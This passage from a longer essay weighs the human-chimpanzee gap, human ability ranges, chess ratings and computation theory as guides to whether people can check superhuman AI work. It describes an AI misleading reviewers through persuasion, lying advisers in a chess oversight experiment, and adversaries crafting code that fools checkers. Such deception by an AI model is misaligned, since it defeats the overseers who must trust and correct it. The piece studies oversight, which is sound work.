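The comparison with chimpanzees usually assumes that one large step in general intelligence, an ability that helps with every kind of mental task, separates them from us. If that is wrong, the gap between the two species is a poor guide to how far an AI system might get ahead of people. Psychologists and neuroscientists have counted brain cells and given apes and children the same problems, but they haven't settled what the difference consists of. Laland and Seed (2021) still call it "poorly understood" in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*.

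### Three times the brain

A human brain weighs about 1.3 to 1.4 kilograms, a little over three times as much as a chimpanzee's, which weighs about 0.4. It also has about three times as many neurons. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 86 billion for humans and an estimated 28 billion for chimpanzees. Many such figures come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who dissolve brain tissue into an even mixture of cell nuclei and count the nuclei in small samples.

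Having three times as many neurons does not show that a species is three times as intelligent. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, which handles much of perception and reasoning, has only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many as the human cortex, which has about 16 billion.

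Even the number of cortical neurons isn't proportional to intelligence. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, cites a study in which people's counts ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, which doesn't imply that the person with the most was twice as intelligent as the person with the fewest.

Intelligence also has no natural unit. Suppose a person solves 60 problems on a test and a chimpanzee solves 20. If the tester adds ten easy problems that both can solve, the ratio of their scores falls from 3 to 2.3, although neither has changed.

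Neuron counts are more useful for showing what kind of brain humans have. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the mass expected for a primate brain with that many neurons, and the expected share of them in the cortex. Only the total number of neurons is remarkable. One possible exception is the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* gives its share of the neocortex as nearly 30% in humans and 17% in chimpanzees, though more recent work suggests that the prefrontal cortex mostly grew in proportion to the rest of the brain.

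The genetic change behind this growth may have been small. The cells that produce neurons spend longer on one stage of division in humans than in chimpanzees. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that minor changes in gene regulation could have enlarged the brain by extending its growth before birth. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a small change in brains can have large effects, but it doesn't show that the extra neurons made people better at everything.

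### The same tests for toddlers and apes

If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should outperform apes by about the same amount on every kind of task. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They chose children too young for school to have made a difference. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, and the social ones involved learning from a demonstration, communicating and working out what someone saw or wanted.

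| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a hidden reward after its location changes | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding a hidden reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
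| Understanding someone's cue to where a reward is | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Gesturing towards a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, but about twice as well on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for learning from others, which appear early and let children learn everything else that people in their culture know. The researchers call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

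The size of the social gap depends heavily on one task. The overall social score gives equal weight to communication, understanding other minds and learning from demonstrations, but only one task, with three trials, measured learning from demonstrations. Without that task, the children would average 68.5% and the chimpanzees 48.5%, which would shrink the gap from 38 percentage points to 20.

The children also did better on physical tasks that required judging a hidden cause before acting, such as what was making a noise. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that the special human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

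The tie on physical tasks is weak evidence about adults. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years left to grow. A supporter of the general intelligence explanation could say that the human advantage appears later. Herrmann and colleagues would attribute most of that later advantage to what children learn from others. Since children grow and learn at the same time, testing toddlers can't distinguish between the two explanations.

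### Whether the tests were fair to the apes

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the groups differed in more than species. They list Herrmann's experiment among nine papers in which the apes and children also differed in testing location, preparation, recruitment and procedure. In eight of the nine, including Herrmann's, they differed in age too.

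Preparation is probably the most important of these for the social tasks. The children had lived since birth among people who point at things and look at what they are talking about, while most captive apes have had much less experience of this. In an earlier experiment on finding hidden objects from a pointing gesture, children did better than apes on average. But when Leavens later compared the children with only the two apes that had grown up in human surroundings, they performed about equally well. Two animals are weak evidence about a species, but this result suggests that upbringing matters.

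The criticism of the testing environment is less convincing when applied to Herrmann's experiment. Leavens and colleagues point out that apes sat in cages and children did not, and that barriers impair dogs' performance. But Herrmann and colleagues report that the children and some of the apes faced the experimenter through the same kind of Plexiglas window. They also found that the apes approached unfamiliar people and objects more boldly than the children did, so shyness probably doesn't explain the apes' low social scores.

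Leavens and colleagues conclude that no sound study has yet shown an essential difference between apes and humans in using or understanding simple gestures, though they accept that a future study might. Michael Tomasello, who took part in Herrmann's experiment, writes in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022) that apes understand what others want, see and know. He adds that they can notice their own uncertainty and look for more information before deciding.

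If the critics are right, apes are closer to toddlers than Herrmann's scores suggest. But the tests may be too crude to detect important differences. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams. A test that barely separates a raven from a chimpanzee could easily miss a difference in general intelligence between a chimpanzee and a child.

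### Ayumu and the numbers

Chimpanzees may beat people at some mental tasks. The best-known example concerns working memory, the ability to keep information in mind for a short time while using it. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) described a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, who had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared in random positions and were soon covered by white squares. Ayumu then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts.

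The numerals stayed visible for as little as 210 milliseconds, too short to look around the screen. At that duration, Ayumu was correct about 79% of the time, and he did almost equally well when the numerals stayed visible for longer. None of the nine university students came close to his accuracy at the shortest duration. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. Ayumu's mother, Ai, scored below the students' average on the same test.

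But Ayumu had worked on number sequences since he was four, while each student took part in a single session. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, let two people practise the task, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy. The original claim had already spread widely by then. The blogger Jason Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, corrected his earlier post, which had judged the chimpanzees better at the task.

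It is less clear who would win with longer sequences. *The Chimp Challenge*, by Roberts and Quillinan, tested about 170 people on an online version of the task. With five numerals, 66 players came within five percentage points of Ayumu. This is limited evidence that people can match him, because the researchers had selected players who did well, half of all players completed 24 trials or fewer, and the numbers always ran from 1 upwards without gaps. With nine numerals, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts at the shortest duration, whereas Matsuzawa has reported chimpanzees getting eight numerals right about 80% of the time. Roberts and Quillinan therefore still considered chimpanzees better at the task, although few of their volunteers had practised as much as Ayumu.

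Remembering where numbers appeared is only one part of working memory. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2021) review a wider range of experiments and estimate that chimpanzees can hold two items in mind, give or take one, compared with seven, give or take two, for adult humans. That would put chimpanzees at the level of a four- or five-year-old child. The estimate originally came from observations of chimpanzees cracking nuts, which requires combining a nut, a hammer and an anvil.

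Other estimates of ape working memory are higher. In a 2019 experiment, chimpanzees searched containers for food and had to avoid returning to the ones they had already tried. According to Seed Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, they did about as well as seven-year-old children. The human figure is also uncertain, because people seem to remember seven items partly by using memory tricks and may hold only about four without them. The human advantage in working memory could therefore be less than twofold or more than threefold, depending on the task and what counts as an item.

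### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed that only humans understand relations between relations. The online encyclopedia OECS gives the example "A is to A as B is to B." To test this, a researcher might show a chimpanzee a pair of circles and then let it choose between a pair of squares and a pair made up of a triangle and a star. The squares are the better match only because each pair consists of two identical shapes. An animal that compares only the individual shapes has no reason to choose the squares.

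This ability would help with more than puzzles. Someone who knows that water flows from high pressure to low pressure can use the same relation to understand how current flows from high voltage to low voltage. Penn and his colleagues thought the ability could also explain why humans are better at abstract thought, causal reasoning and invention.

In 1997, Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen reported that a few chimpanzees that had already learned to use tokens as symbols passed tests like this. Chimpanzees may have some of the ability, or they may have solved the problem in a simpler way, such as by noticing how varied each pair looks. If learning to use tokens enabled them to pass, the boundary between the species is less firm than Penn and his colleagues suggest.

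If they are right, relational reasoning could be the threshold that Vinding thinks a species can cross only once. But this gives little guidance on whether AI systems could cross another threshold, because chimpanzees couldn't name the ability they lack, and people might not be able to name one that they lack either.

### More information at once

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) that humans differ from apes mainly in how much information they can store and pass between mental systems in a given time. They think no single special ability of the kind Penn and others propose exists. They point out that other researchers have given the leading role to grammar, imitation, geometry or understanding other minds, and that these can't all be the one key ability. Chimpanzees also have some success in each area,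 as one would expect if they had less of the same capacity.

Researchers gave children and other primates a puzzle box that they could open in one, two or three stages. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one or two stages from others, but only the children, aged three and four, learned all three. A test of social learning may therefore partly measure how many steps an animal can keep in mind.

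A small increase in capacity can produce an entirely new skill. OECS uses the sequence ABAB to explain this point. An animal has to remember four items to notice that the sequence repeats. In general, an animal that sees each item only once has to remember at least two full copies of a pattern, so

longest pattern it can notice = half the number of items it can remember

An animal that can remember only three items will never notice the pattern in ABAB, however often it sees the sequence. An animal that can remember four items can notice it, and one that can remember six can also notice the pattern in ABCABC.

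This account fits the human brain's resemblance to an enlarged version of other primate brains, but it does not easily explain the toddlers' higher social scores. If an adult chimpanzee's working memory matches that of a four-year-old, many of the chimpanzees in Herrmann's experiment probably had more working memory than the toddlers. That could explain why they kept up on the physical tasks, but not why they did so badly at learning from a demonstration. Either working memory is only part of the explanation, or the tests were as unfair to the apes as Leavens and colleagues say.

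If capacity is what separates humans from apes, a step like the one from ape to human could happen many times, because each increase in capacity makes some longer pattern noticeable. Computers aren't bound by the biological limits on brains, so this would be the most worrying explanation if people had to check AI systems' work entirely in their heads.

But people can write things down. Suppose an AI system finds that a sequence of 1,000 symbols repeats every 250. Nobody could notice this while hearing the symbols once, but anyone with a printed copy could confirm it by comparing each symbol with the one 250 places earlier, remembering only two symbols at a time. A chimpanzee couldn't use this method, because it couldn't follow the instructions. Writing helps less when the checker has to understand many parts of an argument together, as in informal reasoning that is hard to divide into steps.

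### Knowledge that builds up

A third explanation is culture. In *What Makes Humans Smart?* (Harvard Magazine, 2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brilliance comes mainly from people sharing information within communities and across generations. This process is called cumulative culture when each generation improves on what it inherits. Over time, it lets people do things that none of them could have worked out alone.

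Exact counting seems to depend on language. OECS describes research showing that people need number words to have precise concepts of larger numbers, so only humans have these concepts, though not all humans do. The children in Herrmann's experiment, who had begun to talk but had not yet studied arithmetic, judged quantities about as well as the apes did.

Archaeology provides evidence about how much people can gain without better brains. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) analyses sequences of signs made by early hunter-gatherers in Europe. These sequences could encode about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, a Mesopotamian forerunner of writing that appeared more than 30,000 years later. Later protocuneiform could encode more. The hunter-gatherers apparently had enough mental capacity for such a system long before anyone developed one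 into writing.

Chimpanzees also learn from each other, but researchers disagree about how much. In 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues published an experiment with 66 chimpanzees in two groups. For three months, the chimpanzees had a puzzle box and everything they needed to open it, but none succeeded. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group to open the box, and fourteen others later learned the skill. Chimpanzees can therefore learn from others a skill that they fail to invent themselves, which many researchers had thought only humans could do.

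By contrast, chimpanzees scored 10% on Herrmann's demonstration task, in which they had three trials with a human demonstrator. The chimpanzees in the later experiment could watch members of their own group for weeks, and 14 of the 64 untrained animals learned the skill. This still falls short of cumulative culture, because humans had designed the skill and the chimpanzees did not improve it.

If culture explains most of the difference, the step that separated humans from chimpanzees is unlikely to happen again in the same form, because AI systems already learn from what people have written, as Pope pointed out. AI systems could still build up knowledge faster than people can study it, but people could learn any particular part of it.

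The explanations can also each be partly true. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that greater capacity supports cultural learning. According to OECS, Laland and Seed suggest that humans may be unique in having a particular combination of abilities, each of which exists in some other species. Several modest advantages could then have a very large effect together. For example, a slightly better memory lets a child copy a longer procedure, and that procedure may be a way of making records that help everyone remember more.

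A combination like this could produce a sudden change without any large step in general intelligence. It also means even a precise measure of the difference between humans and chimpanzees wouldn't be enough to predict how much of an AI system's work people could check, since that also depends on which abilities give the system its advantage.

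## Measuring how far a system is above human ability

Differences in ability between people may be a better unit than the gap between humans and chimpanzees for measuring how far a system is ahead of the best human experts. The chimpanzee comparison doesn't show how large that lead can get before the system is more than modestly superhuman. Ordinary scientists often have to judge the work of much better ones. If a system's lead over the best human is small compared with the best human's lead over ordinary humans, these scientists' experience may be some guide to checking the system.

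### How far the best people are ahead of ordinary ones

Much of the evidence on this question is in *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies the progress of AI. It cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, in which the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones, who were the most numerous. Programmers may also differ by a factor of ten, though people dispute this. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Most of the people in these comparisons were probably already better than average at the work.

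AI Impacts concludes that the range of human ability is wide compared with the range below it, contrary to Yudkowsky's scale, which puts the village idiot almost next to Einstein. The group accepts that training and other skills may explain part of the difference between people. Productivity is also a doubtful measure of how hard someone's work is to check, because a scientist who publishes ten times as many papers as a colleague hasn't necessarily written papers that are ten times harder to referee.

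AI Impacts does not try to estimate how far ability could extend beyond that of the best people, and a wide human range isn't enough to work it out. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, so a hundred damaged copies would perform very differently from each other, but that variation wouldn't show how easy it would be to improve the original. Harmful mutations may produce some of the variation among people in a similar way. The fastest sprinters are about twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres, but that ratio can't be used to predict the speed of a car.

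Machines have crossed the human range, or part of it, at very different speeds. According to AI Impacts, chess programs needed roughly forty years to get from a rating of 1300 to 2800, and Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. On the quiz show Jeopardy, a machine went from the level of a weaker champion to beyond the best in two or three years. Most of these examples are board games, and AI Impacts warns that its page may be out of date. Yudkowsky's more recent estimate for AI in general is about five years from the village idiot's apparent level to Einstein's, which suggests that slow progress in board games is a poor guide to how much time people will have to practise checking AI systems' work.

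### Chess ratings above the human champion

Chess can show how much room there is above human ability, because programs have been stronger than the best humans for more than twenty years and Elo ratings measure the difference. In 2020, Vinding gave ratings of about 300 for an early beginner and 2882 for the human record, held by Magnus Carlsen, and estimated about 3600 for the best possible player. By these figures, Carlsen's peak is more than 2,500 points above a beginner and only about 700 below the best possible player. Across the smaller gap, the weaker player can expect to score about 1.5% of the points, equivalent to three draws and 97 losses in 100 games.

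Chess programs now have ratings above 3600. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against each other, gave Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 3792 in May 2026. The group's highest rating in March 2013 was 3320, according to a list copied in *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4*, though those games had a different time limit. If Stockfish's rating were on the same scale as Carlsen's peak of 2882, the gap would be 910 points, and Carlsen at his best could expect about 0.5% of the points, or one draw and 99 losses in 100 games.

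But the programs' ratings and Carlsen's may not be on the same scale. CCRL calculated its May ratings from 1,961,809 games, all between programs, and the Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings. So if the testers added 100 points to every program's rating, the ratings would predict those games just as well, but the apparent lead over Carlsen would grow by 100 points. A program's rating can also change a lot between lists from the same group. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and at 3829 in another.

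Games between people and programs could connect the scales, but such one-sided games give little information. Suppose a champion plays 100 games against the best program, draws one and loses 99. The formula then implies a gap of about 920 points. With two draws it implies about 800, and with none the gap is infinite. A chain of weaker programs could provide closer contests, but any error in the formula at one link would carry over to the next.

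So it isn't clear whether the estimated ceiling was too low or the scale used to rate the programs is too high. Vinding's main comparison holds either way, because even a rating of 4093 would be only 1,211 points above Carlsen's best, less than half the gap between him and a beginner.

Science may be very different from chess, where every position has a fixed result under perfect play. A chess program that never makes a move that worsens this result has almost nothing left to improve. Nobody knows of a best possible result in medicine or physics, and a discovery often raises questions that people couldn't have asked before. Science does have practical limits, since even a superhuman biologist studying aging has to wait for mice to grow old, but we can't infer those limits from chess ratings. Vinding also warns that chess doesn't represent all the abilities that matter.

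A rating also doesn't measure whether people can follow the moves. One program might be rated 900 points above a champion because it never makes small mistakes, even though the champion could follow every move. Another might get the same rating with plans that make no sense to him.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. People can still recognize some of what it learned. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the activity inside its neural network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reported a less encouraging result for a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect ideas such as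 control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that assigns a weight to each part of the network's activity. For a given position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with a worse one that it had considered. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity after t moves of each, they looked for the simplest v such that

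v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The simplest v is the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. It describes something that is at least as strong throughout the good plan as throughout the worse one.

Schut and colleagues tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which trained on some positions that illustrated the concept and then had to solve others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts could not be described consistently better with AlphaZero's games than with human games.

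The students were four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. One was rated between 2600 and 2700 and the others between 2700 and 2800, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, which came without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

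| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from another square, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the black king so much that White could later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost.

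These results suggest that the best human players can learn some chess ideas from a superhuman program. But Schut and colleagues call the study only a proof of concept. With so few puzzles, some of the improvement could be luck, and the second set may have been easier. The grandmasters might also have simply learned to look for strange moves. The study had no comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions.

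The experiment also tested learning, which is only part of checking. The grandmasters knew that AlphaZero's solutions were good, so they never had to decide whether to believe them. Even after the lesson, they missed about half of AlphaZero's moves. Someone who can't find a move may still recognize it as good, but the scores don't show how often the grandmasters could tell AlphaZero's plan from an attractive plan that loses.

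### A weak player with lying advisers

Yudkowsky proposed a chess experiment in which the player has to decide which advisers to believe, and volunteers from an online forum played two games of it. In their version, a weak player faced a computer program that should normally beat him. His three advisers were all better players than he was. One wanted him to win and the other two wanted him to lose, but he didn't know which was which.

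In the first game, the player had a rating of very roughly 800 to 900, the program about 1200 to 1300 and the advisers 1500 to 1600. The player won, but at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The liars had given mostly good advice in the first half of the game to earn his trust. One of them talked him out of a worse move that the honest adviser had recommended by mistake. Later, the honest adviser suggested a pawn advance that he thought would win easily, but the others distrusted it because it looked like a sacrifice.

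The second player was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. He lost after one of the liars told him, at the decisive moment, to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but the player was short of time and took the rook. The program immediately took his queen. Afterwards he said he was sure that the adviser who had recommended the capture was lying, but he hadn't realized that there was a second liar.

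He had also misread the notation for at least one move. One participant thought that a beginner who made such mistakes would lose even with three honest advisers, so the game gave little evidence about deception. Another replied that people may understand the key skills in alignment about as well as the first participant's grandmother understands programming. If so, good advisers would have to anticipate beginners' mistakes, and the experiment should test whether they can.

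The gap between the player and his advisers in the first game was about 700 points, the same as Vinding's estimate of the gap between the best human and perfect play. Equal gaps imply the same chance of winning, but not that the advice is equally hard to judge. The first player could often follow what would happen over the next few moves, while the second could barely follow one or two, so his advisers mostly talked about general strategy, where a liar's reasons can sound as good as an honest adviser's. Both games were between amateurs, and the organizer never ran a third. Games between champions and lying superhuman programs would be more informative. Both players could also see how earlier advice had turned out, which people may not be able to do with a plan whose first mistake is disastrous.

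### Counting the gap in human ranges

Some definitions of superhuman ability use the human range itself as the unit. The forecasters behind AI 2027, for example, define a superintelligent AI researcher in this way. The general form is

number of human ranges = (system − best human) / (best human − ordinary human)

If an ordinary performer scores 40, the best human 60 and a system 80, the human range is 20 points and the system is one range above the best human. This measure doesn't depend on the rating scale's zero point or step size, provided that people and systems are rated on the same scale.

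The answer depends on who counts as ordinary. The table is based on the assumption that Stockfish's rating of 3792 and Carlsen's 2882 are comparable, which puts Stockfish 910 points above the best human.

| Who counts as ordinary | Rating | Distance to the best human | Stockfish's lead in human ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early beginner, according to Vinding | 300 | 2,582 | 0.35 |
| A beginner, according to AI Impacts | 800 | 2,082 | 0.44 |
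| A player at the bottom of the "Expert" class | 2000 | 882 | 1.03 |

If a definition required a lead of two human ranges, measured from AI Impacts' beginner, a chess player would need a rating of 7046 to meet it. Carlsen could expect to score about one point in 26 billion games against that player. Such a player may be impossible, and today's programs would fall far short of the definition even though they already beat every human.

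The choice of scale matters too. Suppose an ordinary researcher solves one problem a month, the best human solves 10 and an AI system solves 100. Measured by the number of problems solved, the system is (100 − 10) / (10 − 1) = 10 human ranges above the best human. But it's ten times as productive as the best human, who is ten times as productive as an ordinary researcher. If equal ratios count as equal steps, as they do for odds on the Elo scale, the system is only one human range ahead.

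Neither number measures whether the best human could check the system's work. Even if ordinary researchers can check the best researcher's papers, the best researcher may not be able to check the papers of a system one human range further on. The ordinary researchers may have used the same textbooks as the best one, and they can ask other experts for help. The system might solve its 100 problems with familiar methods, in which case the main difficulty is finding time to read the solutions, or with methods that nobody else knows.

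### Uneven ability

All these measures place people and AI systems on a single scale. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel object in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that no such scale exists for intelligence in general. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and many equally reasonable ways to weight them.

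Suppose a system scores 90 for mathematics and 40 for practical judgement, while an expert scores 60 and 70. If the two abilities count equally, both average 65. The system leads by 73 to 63 if mathematics counts twice as much, but the expert leads by 67 to 57 if practical judgement does. None of these weightings is the correct one, so there is no single answer to which is more intelligent.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses don't fit the pattern people are used to. A program might outperform people at recognizing most images and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Such a mistake doesn't prove that the program lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. A high IQ score also doesn't show that an AI system has the other abilities that usually go with one in humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel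 expect AI systems to become superhuman in many respects without their abilities as a whole ever resembling a person's.

This is a strong objection to using one number for everything, but it doesn't make all comparisons arbitrary. If a system were better than people at every relevant task, it would score higher however the tasks were weighted. A single number also loses less information when abilities rise and fall together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mainly argue that people shouldn't assume AI abilities do.

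The weak spots in an otherwise superhuman system are useful to a person checking its work. *Playing Chess With the Devil* describes teams of people and chess programs that, at least until recently, made better moves than programs alone. This was surprising, since the people were much weaker players. The people helped partly by choosing between moves when the programs disagreed, so they didn't have to find the move themselves. Similarly, a doctor who can't follow the chemistry in an AI system's plan for a drug trial might notice that the elderly patients won't manage to take twelve pills a day.

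But the doctor's better knowledge of the patients protects only against mistakes of that kind. If the chemistry is wrong, the trial may still harm the patients. So before relying on a reviewer, it makes sense to ask which parts of the plan could cause serious harm and whether the reviewer can check them. Several reviewers with different strengths may be able to check more of the plan, as in the proposal to divide checking by expertise.

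Uneven ability can also mislead a checker about where to look. A reviewer who receives a brilliant proof from a human mathematician can usually assume that the simple arithmetic is right. That assumption may be wrong for an AI system, so reviewers have to check easy steps they would normally skip. These checks take time but little skill, and people can do them even when the rest of the work is beyond them.

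An AI system could also surpass humans by a wider margin at persuasion than at the work itself. If it were slightly better than the best researchers at designing experiments but far better at writing convincing reports, its research ability would be a poor guide to how easily it could mislead a reviewer. Developers would therefore need to measure its skill at getting past a check separately, as Engels and colleagues did, for each kind of work they wanted to delegate.

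## What the theory of computation says about checking

People who think checking work is easier than producing it often have the theory of computation in mind. This theory studies how many steps a computer needs to solve a problem or to check a solution.

### Problems with answers that are easy to check

Suppose someone asks whether a certain map of 100 regions can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring regions differ. There are 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, ways to colour the map, and nobody knows a method that quickly settles the question for every large map. But anyone who has a correct colouring can prove that three colours are enough by showing it to a checker, who only has to compare each pair of neighbours. A map of 100 regions has at most 294 such pairs.

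An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve a problem quickly doesn't need a proof. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with quickly checkable proofs can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved this.

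Researchers are also unsure how much time the hardest problems in NP need. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) cites an October 2026 preprint, credited to Anthropic's Claude, whose title claims an unexpectedly fast algorithm for one of the best-known of these problems. Even if the claim is right, it wouldn't settle P versus NP, because the algorithm could still take longer than polynomial time.

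If P and NP differ, some problems are much easier to check than to solve. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this can't show that most problems are like that. Membership in NP also guarantees a short proof only when the answer is yes. If three colours aren't enough for a map, there may be no short proof of that.

### A program that halts

Wentworth gave an example in which producing is easier than checking. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, since it can just print a single word and end. But no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

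Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will halt or run forever. In modern terms, the proof supposes that such a program, H, exists. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H predicts that D halts and halting if H predicts that D runs forever. H would be wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

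Even a very short program can be hard to check. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that isn't the sum of two primes. To know whether it halts, a checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove for more than 250 years.

The producer has an advantage here because he can choose any program he likes, while the checker has to work with whatever he is given. Programmers, for example, often find it easier to write code than to check someone else's, because when writing they can keep to techniques they understand.

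One reader replied that the checker can be choosy too. If he asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one he gets does, he can reject it. The reader compared this to a customer asking for a pile of sand more than six inches high. The customer doesn't need an instrument that can tell 6.000001 inches from six, because he can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a checker could accept only programs that come with a proof that they halt.

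This policy does more harm the more good work lacks such a proof. A payroll program goes through a list of employees once, so it's easy to show that it halts. But if Yudkowsky is right that every plan worth having relies on facts people don't know, a checker who insists on proof will reject all of those plans and miss their benefits, as Conitzer's ants go without the antifungal.

The checker also has to know when he can't judge something. Wentworth said an adversary would look for programs that seem obviously fine to the checker but aren't. The reader expected that someone could then point out the trick. He had looked at entries from a contest for harmful code that appears innocent, and thought laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once they knew where it was. Wentworth answered that people wouldn't notice the cases that fooled everyone. He also thought the unreliability of juries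 shows that people can miss a flaw even when a lawyer explains it. With software, an outcome check can often settle whether a flaw is real, because someone who claims to have found a security hole can use it to break in.

### Choosing a refrigerator

Whether a program halts and how many correct three-colourings a map has are at least exact questions. Nobody knows a short proof that such a count is right, but anyone can describe a slow way to find it, which is to try every colouring and count the ones that work.

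A participant in one of these discussions contrasted problems like this with choosing the refrigerator that best fits a buyer's long-term values. Nobody can write down a procedure for that choice, even for a computer with unlimited time. If someone could write a formula that quickly gave every refrigerator the right score, a computer could easily score them all and pick the best. The buyer's difficulty is that he has no such formula, so results about NP and the halting problem don't show how hard it is to check a salesman's recommendation.

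Much of alignment research is in the same position. Whether a theorem follows from its assumptions and whether a program meets a written specification are formal questions. But nobody has defined "this proposal would keep people safe" exactly enough for a computer to evaluate it. Theorems about computation therefore can't settle the argument for questions like this.

Theorists avoid part of the difficulty by treating human judgement as a black box that answers small questions, then asking which larger questions a computer could settle with enough of those answers. This still assumes that someone can state how the large question depends on the small ones. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that research on scalable oversight generally assumes the task belongs to a known class of problems. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), the checker has a full description of the computation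 and lacks only the power to carry it out. The paper leaves open what happens when the checker lacks the description too, as when people train an AI system to do something they don't know how to do.

### What a weak checker can learn by asking

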